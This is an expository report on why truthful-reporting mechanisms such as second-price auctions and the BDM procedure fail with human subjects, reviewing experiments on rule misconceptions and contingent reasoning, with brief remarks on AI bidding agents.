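# Why incentive mechanisms fail with human subjects, and which lessons carry over to AI agents

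## Mechanisms, truthful reporting and how laboratories test them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result, such as a radio licence going to the firm that can make most use of it, and works out rules to produce that result. The designer lacks some of the information needed. Only the firm knows what the licence is worth to it, just as only a student knows which school they prefer, and either may gain by misreporting this. Economists have found rules under which, in theory, nobody gains by misreporting. Yet when experimenters put people under such rules and pay them according to their choices, many report something false and lose money by it. Economists disagree about why. The answer matters for AI agents that bid or forecast, because whether an agent will repeat a human mistake depends on what causes it in humans.

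### Rules, reports and best choices

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. In a sealed-bid auction, the reports are bids, and the rules determine who gets the object and what the winner pays. In the procedure that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, the reports are ranked lists and there are no payments. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is, in theory, a participant's best choice. The best choice can depend on what the other participants do. A strategy-proof mechanism gives the strongest guarantee, because truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other choice whatever the others do.

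Theorists concentrated on truthful reports for a technical reason. The "revelation principle", a result of the 1970s, shows that under some conditions an incentive-compatible mechanism with direct, truthful reports can achieve anything that another mechanism can. Li (2024) points out in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that it hardly mattered to the early theorists whether anybody understood such a mechanism, because they treated mechanisms as metaphors. In 1973 Leonid Hurwicz imagined each person at a console of dials, with everybody's settings together determining who trades what. The dials stood for shopping, haggling and other things people already do competently.

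That changed in the 1990s, when economists began to write the rules of actual markets, and participants had to read those rules and decide what to report. Some participants do this only once in their lives, so they cannot learn from experience. They may also have reason to distrust an assurance that reporting truthfully is in their best interest. The medical match once gave its applicants that assurance when it was false, and Google made the same mistaken claim about its early advertising auctions. As far as Li knows, both were honest errors.

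### Why bidding one's value is a dominant strategy

The standard example of a strategy-proof mechanism is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Stamp sellers used it as early as 1893, but the economist William Vickrey set out its theory in 1961, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Vickrey liked its simplicity, because bidders need only work out what the object is worth to them, "at a considerable saving in mental strain".

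Let *v* be what the object is worth to a bidder and *p* the highest bid among the other bidders, which the bidder does not know and cannot change. Winning brings *v* − *p* and losing brings zero, so the bidder wants to win when *p* is below *v* and to lose when it is above. Bidding *v* achieves this whatever *p* is, so no other bid can do better.

A bidder who bids some amount *b* above *v* gets the same result as by bidding *v* when *p* is below *v*, since either bid wins and pays *p*, and when *p* is above *b*, since either bid loses. The results differ only when *p* falls between *v* and *b*. The higher bid then wins at a price above what the object is worth to the bidder, while the truthful bid loses and costs nothing. If *b* is below *v*, the results differ only when *p* falls between them, and the lower bid then forgoes a gain of *v* − *p*. Ties do not change this, since a tied bid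 either wins or loses. So no bid does better than *v*, whatever the rivals bid.

Suppose the object is worth 40 to the bidder, and the highest rival bid may turn out to be 30, 45 or 60. The bidder's profit is then:

| Bid | Highest rival bid is 30 | Highest rival bid is 45 | Highest rival bid is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 (truthful) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| 65 | 10 | −5 | −20 |

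Raising the bid from 40 to 50 increases the chance of winning, which is presumably why it appeals to bidders. But it adds a win only in the middle column, where the bidder pays 45 for something worth 40. A bid of 42 would earn the same as a bid of 40 in all three columns. Dominance means that a truthful bid never earns less than any other bid, but a small misstatement often earns just as much.

This result depends on the payment rule. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, this bidder could never gain anything by bidding 40. Their best reply to a rival bid of 30 is to bid just above 30, and their best reply to 45 is to lose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains that a bidder in such an auction trades a lower price against a lower chance of winning, and that there is no dominant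 strategy because the right balance depends on what the others do.

### Private and common values

The proof assumes that the bidder knows *v*. This is reasonable when values are private, meaning they depend on the bidder's own tastes or circumstances and would not change if the bidder learned what a rival thought of the item. The Academy's example is the joy of looking at a painting.

In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. An oil lease, for example, covers the same amount of oil whoever wins it, and each company has only its own geologists' estimate of that amount. Suppose each estimate equals the true amount plus an error that averages zero. The company with the highest estimate will bid the most and win, so the winner has probably overestimated. If there are two companies and the one with an estimate of 47 wins, it learns that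 the other's estimate was below 47 and should lower its own. A company that bids without allowing for this risks the winner's curse, which means losing money because winning an auction is itself a sign of having overestimated the object's value.

Nobody can follow the advice "bid your value" in that situation, and the second-price rule no longer supplies a dominant strategy, because the best bid depends on what a bidder can learn from rivals' bids. Most real auctions mix the two cases, since even the painting has a resale price. An experimenter who wants a clean test of truthful reporting needs private values, where the truth is at least well defined.

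### How an experimenter can see a false report

Outside the laboratory, an observer sees the bid but has to guess what the item is worth to the bidder. A bid of 50 might come from an honest bidder with a value of 50 or a confused one with a value of 40. In rare cases, an observer can tell from the report alone that it misstates someone's preferences. Li cites applicants in Israel and Hungary who ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, though the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. Even then, the observer can't be sure what the applicant was thinking.

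In the laboratory, the experimenter sets what the good is worth to each subject. The good is fictitious, but the experimenter tells a subject that it is worth $40 to them and, if they win, pays them $40 in cash minus the price. The $40 is called an induced value. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) set out the theory of this method. If the subject bids $50, the experimenter knows that the report is false by exactly $10. If the experimenter also knows the rival bids, the table above shows how much the error cost the subject.

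Li describes how Kagel, Harstad and Levin used the design in 1987. Their subjects played the same kind of auction 30 times in a row with a new random value each time, and in second-price auctions many bids stayed far from the values. The design also works for beliefs. An experimenter can tell a subject that there is a 30 percent chance somebody will pick a red urn, and then pay for a forecast. An honest forecast is 30 percent. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, call any other forecast false, but note that the word implies nothing about whether the subject understood. In this literature, a false report is one that doesn't match the value or probability the subject was given, and an intention to deceive is only one possible cause.

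The method requires that subjects prefer more cash to less, that their choices change what they earn in a way they understand, and that the cash outweigh anything else the choice brings, such as mental effort, boredom or the pleasure of beating another subject. If a subject values the pleasure of winning at $10, a bid of $50 on a $40 token is an honest report of a value that the experimenter only partly induced. So a gap between bid and induced value shows that the theory's prediction failed, but not that the subject made a mistake.

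### Behavioural incentive compatibility

A mechanism can therefore be strategy-proof in theory and still collect false reports. This also happens outside laboratories. The review *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* found that a substantial share of participants across several countries misreported to one strategy-proof matching procedure. Danz and colleagues argue that designers should adopt a stricter standard, behavioural incentive compatibility, which a mechanism meets only if real participants report truthfully when shown the incentives. They offer two deliberately weak conditions for checking it.

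One condition is that information about the incentives should make people more truthful. To test this, the experimenter gives two groups the same task, prize and payment rule. The experimenter tells everyone that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning, but shows only one group the exact chances attached to each possible report. The comparison also separates two sources of error, since false reports in the group without numbers must come from the task itself, and any additional false reports in the other group come from the incentives.

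The other condition is that most people should choose the supposedly best option when they see only the incentives. To test this, the experimenter drops the forecast or auction and shows subjects only the menu of payoffs it generates. In the auction above, if the three rival bids are equally likely, a bid of 25 always pays nothing, a bid of 40 gives a one-in-three chance of $10, and a bid of 50 gives the same chance of $10 plus a one-in-three chance of losing $5. If most subjects passed over the option that corresponds to 40, explaining the auction more clearly would do little good. Danz and colleagues applied their own tests to the binarized scoring rule, which pays for forecasts with chances of winning a fixed prize, and it failed both conditions.

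A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), sorts existing experiments into indirect tests, which look at behaviour within the mechanism, and direct tests, which look at how people respond to its incentives. The comparison of informed and uninformed groups is an indirect test, and the bare menu is a direct one. An indirect test stays close to what a designer cares about, but a bad result can have many causes, from confusing instructions to wrong guesses about rivals. A direct test removes most of these causes, but it cannot on its own distinguish people who failed to work out the best item from people who worked it out and preferred another. Even if a mechanism meets both conditions, a third of its participants could still report falsely.

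The term has a second meaning in economics. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, uses it for a way of forecasting behaviour that assumes people pursue their interests with some specific imperfection, such as overlooking a sales tax added at the till. From here on, this report uses the term as Danz and colleagues do, for a property that a mechanism has or lacks.

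### Two kinds of AI agent, and five explanations

Two kinds of AI agent can take the human subject's place. The first learns inside the mechanism by reinforcement learning. It starts by bidding more or less at random, receives its profit after each auction as a number, and adjusts so that bids followed by higher reward become more likely. Nobody explains the rules to it. The second is a language model, a program that its developers first train to predict the next word across a large body of text and then train further by reinforcement learning on tasks where people or other programs score its answers. An experimenter gives it the rules in writing, states its value and reads the bid from its reply. Its training text very probably contains the proof above, along with a lot of human advice about never offering the full price. Induced values carry over better to the first kind of agent, because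 profit is its only reward. A language model that reads "you will receive $40 less the price" receives no money, and unless somebody trains it on that profit, it responds to the sentence only as part of the text it was given.

There are five competing explanations for the human failures. People may confuse the rules with more familiar ones, for example by treating a second-price auction as if the winner paid their own bid. They may struggle with contingent reasoning, which means comparing choices case by case across events nobody has yet observed. The table above lays out this comparison, but an unaided bidder must do it in their head. People may also misjudge what others will do, which hurts them when their best choice depends on it, as in an auction for an oil lease. They might eventually learn to report truthfully, but feedback teaches them too slowly because a false report often doesn't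 reduce their payoff. Finally, people may understand the rules but want something the design left out, such as the pleasure of winning.

Each of these explanations predicts something different for a machine. If slow feedback is the only cause of people's mistakes, an agent that plays a million auctions should make the same mistakes early and stop making them later. If people err because they confuse one set of rules with another, a language model should be more likely to make mistakes than that agent, because the agent has encountered only one set of rules and the model's training text contains many.

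## The view that people mistake one set of rules for another

A subject who bids $30 for a $40 token in a second-price auction may mistakenly believe that winners pay their own bids. If they did, $30 might be a good choice. Economists who favour this explanation use the term "game form" to mean how possible choices lead to outcomes and payoffs. A subject with a game form misconception misunderstands these rules but may choose sensibly given what they believe.

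The best-known evidence comes from a procedure that experimenters use to find out what things are worth to people.

### How the BDM procedure works

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, or BDM, dates from 1964 and needs only one participant. In the selling version, the owner of an item states the lowest price they would accept. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated price, the owner sells the item at the drawn price. Otherwise, the owner keeps it. The drawn price takes the place of the highest rival bid in a second-price auction. The stated price determines whether the item sells, but not the sale price.

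Suppose the item is a card that the experimenter will redeem for $2. The seller then ends up with:

| Stated price | Random price is $1 | Random price is $3 | Random price is $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1 | $3 | $6 |
| $2 (truthful) | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| $5 | $2 | $2 | $6 |

If a card is worth $2 to its seller, stating 50 cents risks selling it for $1, and stating $5 risks missing a sale at $3. Stating $2 avoids both mistakes, so it is a dominant strategy.

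The cost of a mistake depends on which prices are likely. If all prices from $0 to $8 are equally likely, a seller who states a price *b* above $2 has a (*b* − 2)/8 chance of missing a profitable sale, and a missed sale costs (*b* − 2)/2 on average. The expected loss is therefore (*b* − 2)²/16, which is about 6 cents for a stated price of $3 and 56 cents for $5.

Changing one rule of BDM, so that a seller who sells receives the price they stated, makes it a first-price procedure. As in a first-price auction, the truthful price can then never bring a gain. A seller who states *b* has an expected gain of (*b* − 2)(8 − *b*)/8, which is highest at $5, halfway between the card's value and the top of the price range. A seller who mistakes BDM for a first-price procedure, cares only about average earnings and makes no other mistake will therefore state $5. If the top price rises by a dollar, this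 seller will ask for 50 cents more, whereas a seller who understands BDM will still state $2.

### The $2 card

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave students a card of this kind in class. Each student wrote an offer price on the front, then uncovered the random price on the back, which could be up to $8. Only 16.7 percent stated a price within 5 cents of $2. On a second attempt, after seeing the result of the first, 31.1 percent did.

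The experiment is persuasive because the card was worth a known amount of cash. Economists had often used BDM to demonstrate the endowment effect, in which people who own an item demand more for it than others will pay. A common explanation is that preferences depend on a reference point, so an owner experiences a sale as a loss. If a student asks $5 for a mug, an experimenter can't tell whether the price reflects attachment or a mistake. But it is hard to see why anyone would be attached to a slip of paper that they can exchange for $2. Cason and Plott had therefore produced inflated selling prices that no unusual preference explained, and they warned that mistakes in other experiments could also be misread as preferences. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it has.

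The students' errors also followed a pattern, with stated prices too high more often than too low, and higher when the top of the price range was higher, as first-price reasoning predicts. Some students said afterwards that they should receive the price they had written down. Cason and Plott concluded that a number of students thought whoever made the lowest offer would win and receive that price, but allowed that other misconceptions were possible. The mistake is easy to make because in most familiar sales, the seller gets the price they agreed to.

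### A game in which the lower number wins

Plott had already studied a similar problem with other colleagues in *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (Chou, McConnell and colleagues, 2008). In the game they used, two people each choose a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the choices are 20 and 50, the average is 35 and two-thirds of it is about 23, so 20 wins. The lower number always wins because the average is halfway between the two choices, so two-thirds of it is closer to the lower one. Choosing zero is therefore a dominant strategy with two players, though not with more.

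Many subjects don't choose zero. Chou and colleagues attributed this to how the game was presented rather than to an inability to think strategically, as some researchers had concluded. Some subjects in Chou and colleagues' experiment didn't recognise the game in abstract form, but subjects did choose the dominant strategy in a game with the same structure and a familiar setting.

That is good evidence against a fixed inability, but weaker evidence that subjects had mistaken one game for another. A familiar setting may help people recognize which game they are playing, but it may also spare them from having to work out that the lower number wins. We can't tell from better choices alone which kind of help mattered.

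### Do people make first-price offers?

If people mistake BDM for a first-price procedure, they should state similar prices under both sets of rules, and those prices should work well under first-price rules. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, tested this by giving subjects both kinds of task. They broadly replicated the original result, with even fewer correct answers (7.9 percent on the first attempt and 13.5 percent on the second). But no single misconception could explain choices in both the BDM task and closely related tasks. In the working-paper version, they concluded that, at a minimum, subjects must also have had other misconceptions.

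In one comparison, subjects saw the two tasks side by side, with a warning that they were different, and still treated them as the same. This supports the general idea that people fail to notice which rules apply, but it does not show that they had first-price rules in mind.

Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, ran a cleaner comparison with 269 students in Athens. The card was worth €5 and random prices went up to €8, so the best price to state was €5 under BDM and €6.50 under first-price rules. Each student saw only one set of rules, and the instructions differed only in whether a student could sell "at the posted price" or "at your offer price". The researchers also made some students remember six letters while they decided, and others only one. They expected that students with less attention to spare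 would more often mistake the harder BDM task for the easier first-price one.

Among BDM students with one letter to remember, 15 percent stated about €5 and only 2 percent about €6.50. With six letters, the shares were 5 and 11 percent, which looks like the confusion that Cason and Plott described. Drichoutis and Nayga rejected that interpretation after fitting a model in which people make errors but choose better-paying offers more often. With six letters to remember, the students' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and random choice would produce a few more offers near €6.50.

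Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Students under first-price rules rarely stated €6.50 either, so a BDM student could have had those rules in mind and still stated another price. For the BDM students, a model that assumed correct understanding also fitted only marginally better than one that assumed first-price confusion. However, when students had only one letter to remember, the prices they stated under the two sets of rules had clearly different distributions. This result is more convincing because it would be surprising if most BDM students had thought they were under first-price rules.

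Mistaking BDM for a first-price procedure explains at most part of the errors. The broader claim that many subjects don't understand the rules they face has much better support, but it is harder to test. Almost any wrong answer fits some misconception, whereas first-price confusion predicts particular numbers. Testing the broader claim therefore requires separate evidence of what each subject understood.

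### Sellers who understood the rules

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, collected that evidence from 140 students in Zurich, who were either buyers or sellers of a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. They replaced the blank space for an offer with a list of 21 prices, from 0 to 20 francs, and asked each subject whether they would trade at each one. Subjects also had to work out what they would earn at every price. They received 2 francs if they got everything right the first time, and had to correct any mistakes before continuing.

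In this version, 70 percent made the best choices, and sellers showed no significant tendency to ask too much. The comparison with Cason and Plott's 16.7 percent slightly favors the list, because prices in whole francs allow a larger margin of error than 5 cents either side of $2. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the trouble with the $2 card came from how the task was presented to the students, though a price list also sets out the possible cases one by one, which helps people who find such comparisons hard. Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues, in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, had similar success with variants of BDM in rural Uganda, where 86 percent of participants bid optimally for a good with an induced value.

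Bartling and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a box of chocolates. Sellers asked roughly twice as much as buyers offered. To rule out confusion, the researchers looked only at subjects who had made the best choices for the card and had calculated every payoff correctly at the first attempt, for both the card and the chocolates. The gap was about as large among these subjects. In the version published in 2015, Bartling and colleagues conclude that the gap can arise without any misconception, which is a more modest claim than the one in their first title.

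This is compatible with Cason and Plott's result, because confusion and something else can both inflate selling prices. But it means that an experimenter who removes the confusion should not expect the endowment effect to disappear.

### Why the range of prices matters

*The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' stated prices tend to move with the top of the price range, which in theory should not affect them. Experimenters who set the top far above what a real buyer would pay may therefore have obtained biased valuations.

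Some economists take this as evidence that preferences depend on context. They suggest that seeing a range of high prices briefly changes what the item is worth to the seller, who then reports the changed value honestly. Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023), in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, argue that the evidence can be explained without such a change. People need effort to work out what an item is worth to them, and the price range affects whether that effort is worthwhile. If nearly every possible price is far above anything a seller would insist on, for example, the seller gains little by working out the exact figure.

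Either account could be right about chocolates, but the range also matters for a card with a known cash value, where there is no preference to shift or discover. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) found this effect in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, a study with more than 3,800 participants across three experiments. The first experiment used cards like Cason and Plott's. They doubt that misunderstanding was the cause, because they had taken strict measures to make sure participants paid attention and understood the procedure.

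A more recent experiment makes it possible to compare explanations by their numbers. In a trial that they registered in November 2025, Drichoutis, Horlick and Palma (2025), in *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism*, planned to offer each participant a $3 card three times, with top prices of $4, $6 and $12. They expected attitudes to risk to explain any change in the stated prices. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026), in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, give the results, which appear here beside what first-price reasoning would recommend:

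| Top of price range | Average stated price | Best first-price offer | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.68 | $3.50 | $2 |
| $6 | $3.41 | $4.50 | $3 |
| $12 | $5.45 | $7.50 | $6 |

Attitudes to risk were unrelated to the size of the shift. First-price confusion doesn't explain the $2.68 average in the top row either. A seller who expects to receive their own stated price has no reason to ask less than $3 for a $3 card, and a truthful seller asks exactly $3, so a mix of the two could not average less than $3. The low average was probably not a fluke, since earlier data that the researchers cite gave $2.70 with the same card and range.

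A tendency to answer near the middle of the range fits the data better. People who are unsure what to answer often avoid the ends of a scale, whatever the scale measures. But when the top price was $6, the middle of the range was also the true value, and sellers still asked for 41 cents more than that on average. If that excess is real, first-price thinking may also have had some influence.

A follow-up trial by the same researchers, *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation* (2026), should separate the two explanations. It keeps the range at $0 to $12 and sets the card's value at $3, $6 or $9. The researchers predict that sellers will ask too much for the $3 card and too little for the $9 card. First-price confusion would make sellers ask too much for all three, and as much as $10.50 for the $9 card. The trial was scheduled for late February 2026, but its registry entry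 has no results because it was last updated a few days before then.

In another trial, *Identifying the Most Efficient Training Method for the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) Mechanism*, Park (2025) planned to compare plain instructions with three kinds of training in a sample of 200. One group takes paid quizzes on the rules and sees the correct answers at once. Another has time to imagine the consequences of different bids and revise its own. For the last group, random prices cluster so that a bad bid is more likely to have a visible cost. The registry entry, from October 2025, has no results either. If confusion about the rules is the main problem, the quizzes should produce most of the improvement. If they don't, people may know the rules but be unable to work out what follows from them.

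## The view that people cannot compare outcomes case by case

A bidder can know every rule of a second-price auction and still not see why bidding $50 for a $40 token is a mistake. The extra $10 matters only if the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and the bidder has to think of that case to notice the mistake. Economists who favour this explanation think that many people know the rules but form an overall impression of each bid instead of comparing the two bids case by case.

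The best-known evidence comes from two auctions that are equivalent in theory but that people play very differently.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

In an ascending clock auction, the price starts low and rises in small steps, and at each step a bidder either stays in or quits for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. Suppose a bidder with a value of $40 plans to quit at $40. If the last rival quits at $30, the bidder wins and earns $10. If that rival stays until $45 or $60, the bidder earns nothing. A sealed bid of $40 in a second-price auction gives the same results, so choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid. In both auctions the truthful choice is dominant, and the price should equal the second-highest value.

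*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared the two formats in the 30-round experiment mentioned earlier, with each subject playing only one of them. Li reports that the price equalled the second-highest value in 76 percent of the clock auctions but in no more than 20 percent of the sealed ones. The clock bidders quickly learned what to do, while prices in the sealed auctions stayed too high to the end.

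*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) points out that the experiment compared only two groups of bidders with two others, and that repeated auctions within one group are not independent observations. But several later experiments found the same pattern.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked more closely at the sealed bids. Their subjects were business and economics students with values between $0 and $28.30, and they counted a bid as truthful if it was within 5 cents of the value:

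| Bidders in the auction | Below value | At value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |

These figures combine two groups of subjects. Kagel and Levin also mention a share below value of less than 4 percent, but that matches only the group that had taken part in other auction experiments.

The direction of these errors is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mistake second-price rules for first-price ones. A bidder who expects to pay their own bid should bid less than their value, and about 90 percent of bids in Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions were below value. In five-bidder auctions where the winner paid the third-highest bid, which makes it profitable to bid above one's value, about 90 percent of bids were above value. The students evidently noticed which payment rule applied. In the second-price auctions, they tended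 to add a roughly constant amount to their values, as if bidding slightly more could only help. Kagel and Levin suggest that people don't naturally ask what they gain from a higher bid when it wins and a truthful bid would have lost.

Other experimenters have found very different rates of truthful bidding. *Auctions*, a survey of the field by Kagel and Levin (2008), reports rates of just under 40 percent, 46 percent and 77 percent for three later experiments. The highest rate comes from Andreoni, Che and Kim, who also found that truthful bidding became much less common, and overbidding more common, when subjects knew their rivals' values. A rate of 77 percent is hard to explain if people have a fixed inability to find the right bid.

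The survey also covers an experiment with people who regularly traded silver dollars on eBay. Only 21 percent of their bids were truthful, and they bid too low about as often as too high. Those who had also sold on eBay underbid more often than those who had only bought (51 percent of bids versus 30 percent). Kagel and Levin think the sellers underbid out of habit, since someone who buys to resell must pay less than the item is worth. This fits the view that people bring rules from familiar markets into the laboratory, so both explanations may be right, but about different bidders.

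### What makes the best choice obvious

Li (2017) turned the difference between the two auctions into a formal definition. Let *S* be a participant's strategy, meaning a complete plan for what to do at every point in the game, and let *S′* be some other strategy. Let *s* stand for everything outside the participant's control, including what rivals do and any random draws, and let *u*(*S*, *s*) be the resulting payoff. In the auctions here, *S* is dominant if, for every alternative *S′* and every *s*,

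*u*(*S′*, *s*) ≤ *u*(*S*, *s*).

The same *s* appears on both sides. To check the inequality, the participant has to hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, compare the two strategies, and repeat the comparison for every other way the rivals might behave.

Obvious dominance requires a different comparison. An "earliest point of departure" is a point at which *S* and *S′* prescribe different actions for the first time, and which the participant could reach by following either. *S* is obviously dominant if, for every *S′* and at every such point,

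the highest possible *u*(*S′*, *s*) ≤ the lowest possible *u*(*S*, *s*),

where each side ranges separately over every *s* that is consistent with having reached that point. The participant only needs to know the best that can happen after deviating and the worst that can happen after not deviating. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if truthful reporting is obviously dominant for every participant, whatever their preferences.

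The clock auction passes this test. If the price is $30, a bidder who values the item at $40 gets zero by quitting. Staying in until $40 yields at least zero, because the bidder either wins at a price no higher than $40 or loses and pays nothing. The best result of deviating is therefore no better than the worst result of the truthful plan. The same is true for a bidder who plans to stay in until $50. That plan matches the truthful one until the price passes $40, so the comparison is made at $41, where they first differ. Quitting there yields zero, and staying in yields at most zero, because any win would cost more than $40.

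In the sealed auction, bidding $40 is not obviously dominant for a bidder who values the item at $40. Bidding $40 and bidding $50 diverge only when the bidder submits a bid, and from that point the best outcome of bidding $50 is better than the worst outcome of bidding $40. A bid of $50 could win at a price of $10, for a profit of $30, while a bid of $40 could lose and earn nothing. If the highest rival bid is $10, a bid of $40 also earns $30, but a bidder can see this only by comparing the two bids against the same rival bid.

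Li also proved a theorem that connects this view with the one about misconceptions. It concerns a bidder who knows which outcomes each bid can lead to, but not which outcomes of different bids go together. In a second-price auction, this bidder knows that any bid will either win at a price no higher than the bid or lose at no cost. The same is true in a third-price auction, where overbidding can be profitable, so the bidder cannot distinguish the two auctions. Li showed that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every game that such a bidder could mistake for the real one. A bidder who can't reason by cases and a bidder who has the wrong rules in mind may therefore submit the same bid, and an experimenter who sees only bids may be unable to tell which bidder made it.

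### Li's experiments

Li tested the definition with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Half of the groups played ten rounds of the sealed auction and the other half played ten of the clock auction. Each group then played ten rounds of a less familiar version, which adds a random surcharge of up to $3 to the price. In the sealed form of this version, the highest bidder wins only if their bid exceeds the second-highest bid plus the surcharge, and pays that sum. In the clock form, the price rises by the amount of the surcharge after the second-last bidder quits. Bidding one's value remains dominant in the sealed form and obviously dominant in the clock form. Li included the surcharge because some people may already know ordinary ascending auctions, but hardly anyone will have seen this version.

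The table shows how far the second-highest bid was, on average, from the second-highest value:

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone had bid truthfully in the standard auction, the winner would have earned about $4 on average, so the typical error with sealed bids was larger than the profit at stake. The clock reduced errors by more than half in every row, but did not eliminate them.

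Li then gave the groups a task without bidding. Four players divide four cash prizes, and a random score determines who has priority. In one version, each player submits a ranked list, and a computer gives each player, in order of priority, the highest prize on their list that is still available. In the other version, players take turns picking from the remaining prizes. Everyone can see each prize's value, so the best list runs from the largest prize to the smallest. Even so, 29 percent of the lists contained an error. As a result, prizes went to the wrong players in 36 percent of the games with lists, compared with 7 percent of the games with turns.

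The most common error was to put the second-best prize first. A player with a poor score may expect somebody else to take the best prize and not want to waste the top spot on it. But an honest list wastes nothing, because the computer moves on to the next prize if the best one is gone. The player has to consider both the case where the best prize is gone and the case where it isn't to see that honesty is at least as good in each.

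One could object that clocks and turns help people learn rather than sparing them a comparison. Levin and colleagues attributed the difference in their auctions to the information bidders receive. EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, an online handbook entry, explains how this might work. A clock bidder who wins above their value always loses money, while a sealed bidder who bids too much often makes a profit anyway. A clock bidder can also watch the price pass their value and quit before losing money.

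But learning can't explain all of Li's results. Li repeated the prize task with 404 new subjects who played it only once, for prizes of up to $15. Without any feedback, 40 percent of games with lists went wrong, compared with 8 percent of games with turns. A special pleasure in winning doesn't easily explain the auction results either, because winning should be just as pleasant in a clock auction, as Kagel and Levin argue in their survey.

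Contingent reasoning may not explain the whole gap. A clock auction also breaks one hard decision into many easy ones and shows bidders when their rivals drop out. In a later experiment that separated these features, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that people made more truthful sealed bids when the framing highlighted the link to a clock auction. Obvious strategy-proofness cannot explain this improvement, because it depends only on the rules, not on how they are described.

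### Removing the uncertainty

Several experiments test contingent reasoning more directly by changing how much of it a task requires. In a 2014 experiment that Li cites, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa found that people have more trouble reasoning about hypothetical events than about events they have observed. Some subjects still chose badly when they knew which event had happened, so they had some difficulty besides hypothetical thinking.

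Esponda and Vespa's *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* compared two presentations of the same decision problems. In each problem, the subject's choice affects the payoff in some cases and not in others. One presentation was standard, and the other focused the subject on the cases in which the choice matters. For example, the second presentation would ask a bidder choosing between $40 and $50 to suppose that the highest rival bid lies between those amounts. People often chose differently under the two presentations, and this accounted for a large part of several well-known anomalies, including overbidding in auctions.

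Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked whether the trouble comes from having several cases to consider or from not knowing which case is real. Their subjects offered to buy a company. A company of value *v* accepts any offer of at least *v* and is then worth 1.5*v* to the buyer. In one treatment there was a single company, and the subject knew that it was equally likely to have a value of 20 or 120. In the other there were two companies, one of each value, and a single offer went to both. The buyer's profits are:

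| Offer | From the company of value 20 | From the company of value 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −30 |

With two companies, the buyer receives the total. With one company, the buyer receives twice the amount in one of the two middle columns, chosen at random, which averages to the same total. Both treatments therefore involve the same offers, cases and arithmetic, and differ only in whether the buyer faces uncertainty. Neither treatment has rival bidders, so buyers cannot go wrong by misjudging a rival or bid high to beat one.

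An offer of 20 is best here unless the buyer is very fond of risk. In five further rounds, the two values were close together, and the higher offer was best whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. With values of 50 and 60, for example, an offer of 60 earns 15 on one company and 30 on the other, while an offer of 50 earns 25 in all. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted subjects as maximizing their payoff only if they chose correctly in both kinds of round. Twice as many subjects did so without uncertainty as with it. The gap was nearly as large in the five rounds alone, where attitudes to risk make no difference.

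The effect is smaller for individual offers. An online appendix by Martinez-Marquina and colleagues reports that 43 percent of offers exactly equaled the lower value with uncertainty, and 54 percent did without it. Many people therefore still made mistakes when they only had to add two known profits.

The researchers also paid subjects to write advice for a future participant. Subjects who had faced two definite companies were much more likely to mention all four profits in the table. Controlling for this shrank the difference between the treatments by more than half, and the rest was not statistically significant. This suggests that uncertainty hurts people mainly by keeping them from listing the cases at all. When both companies exist, a buyer can hardly overlook one of them, but when only one exists, the buyer can easily think about the hoped-for value and forget the other. However, subjects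 wrote the advice after making their choices, so it may partly reflect how well they had already understood the problem.

### Where simpler rules are not available

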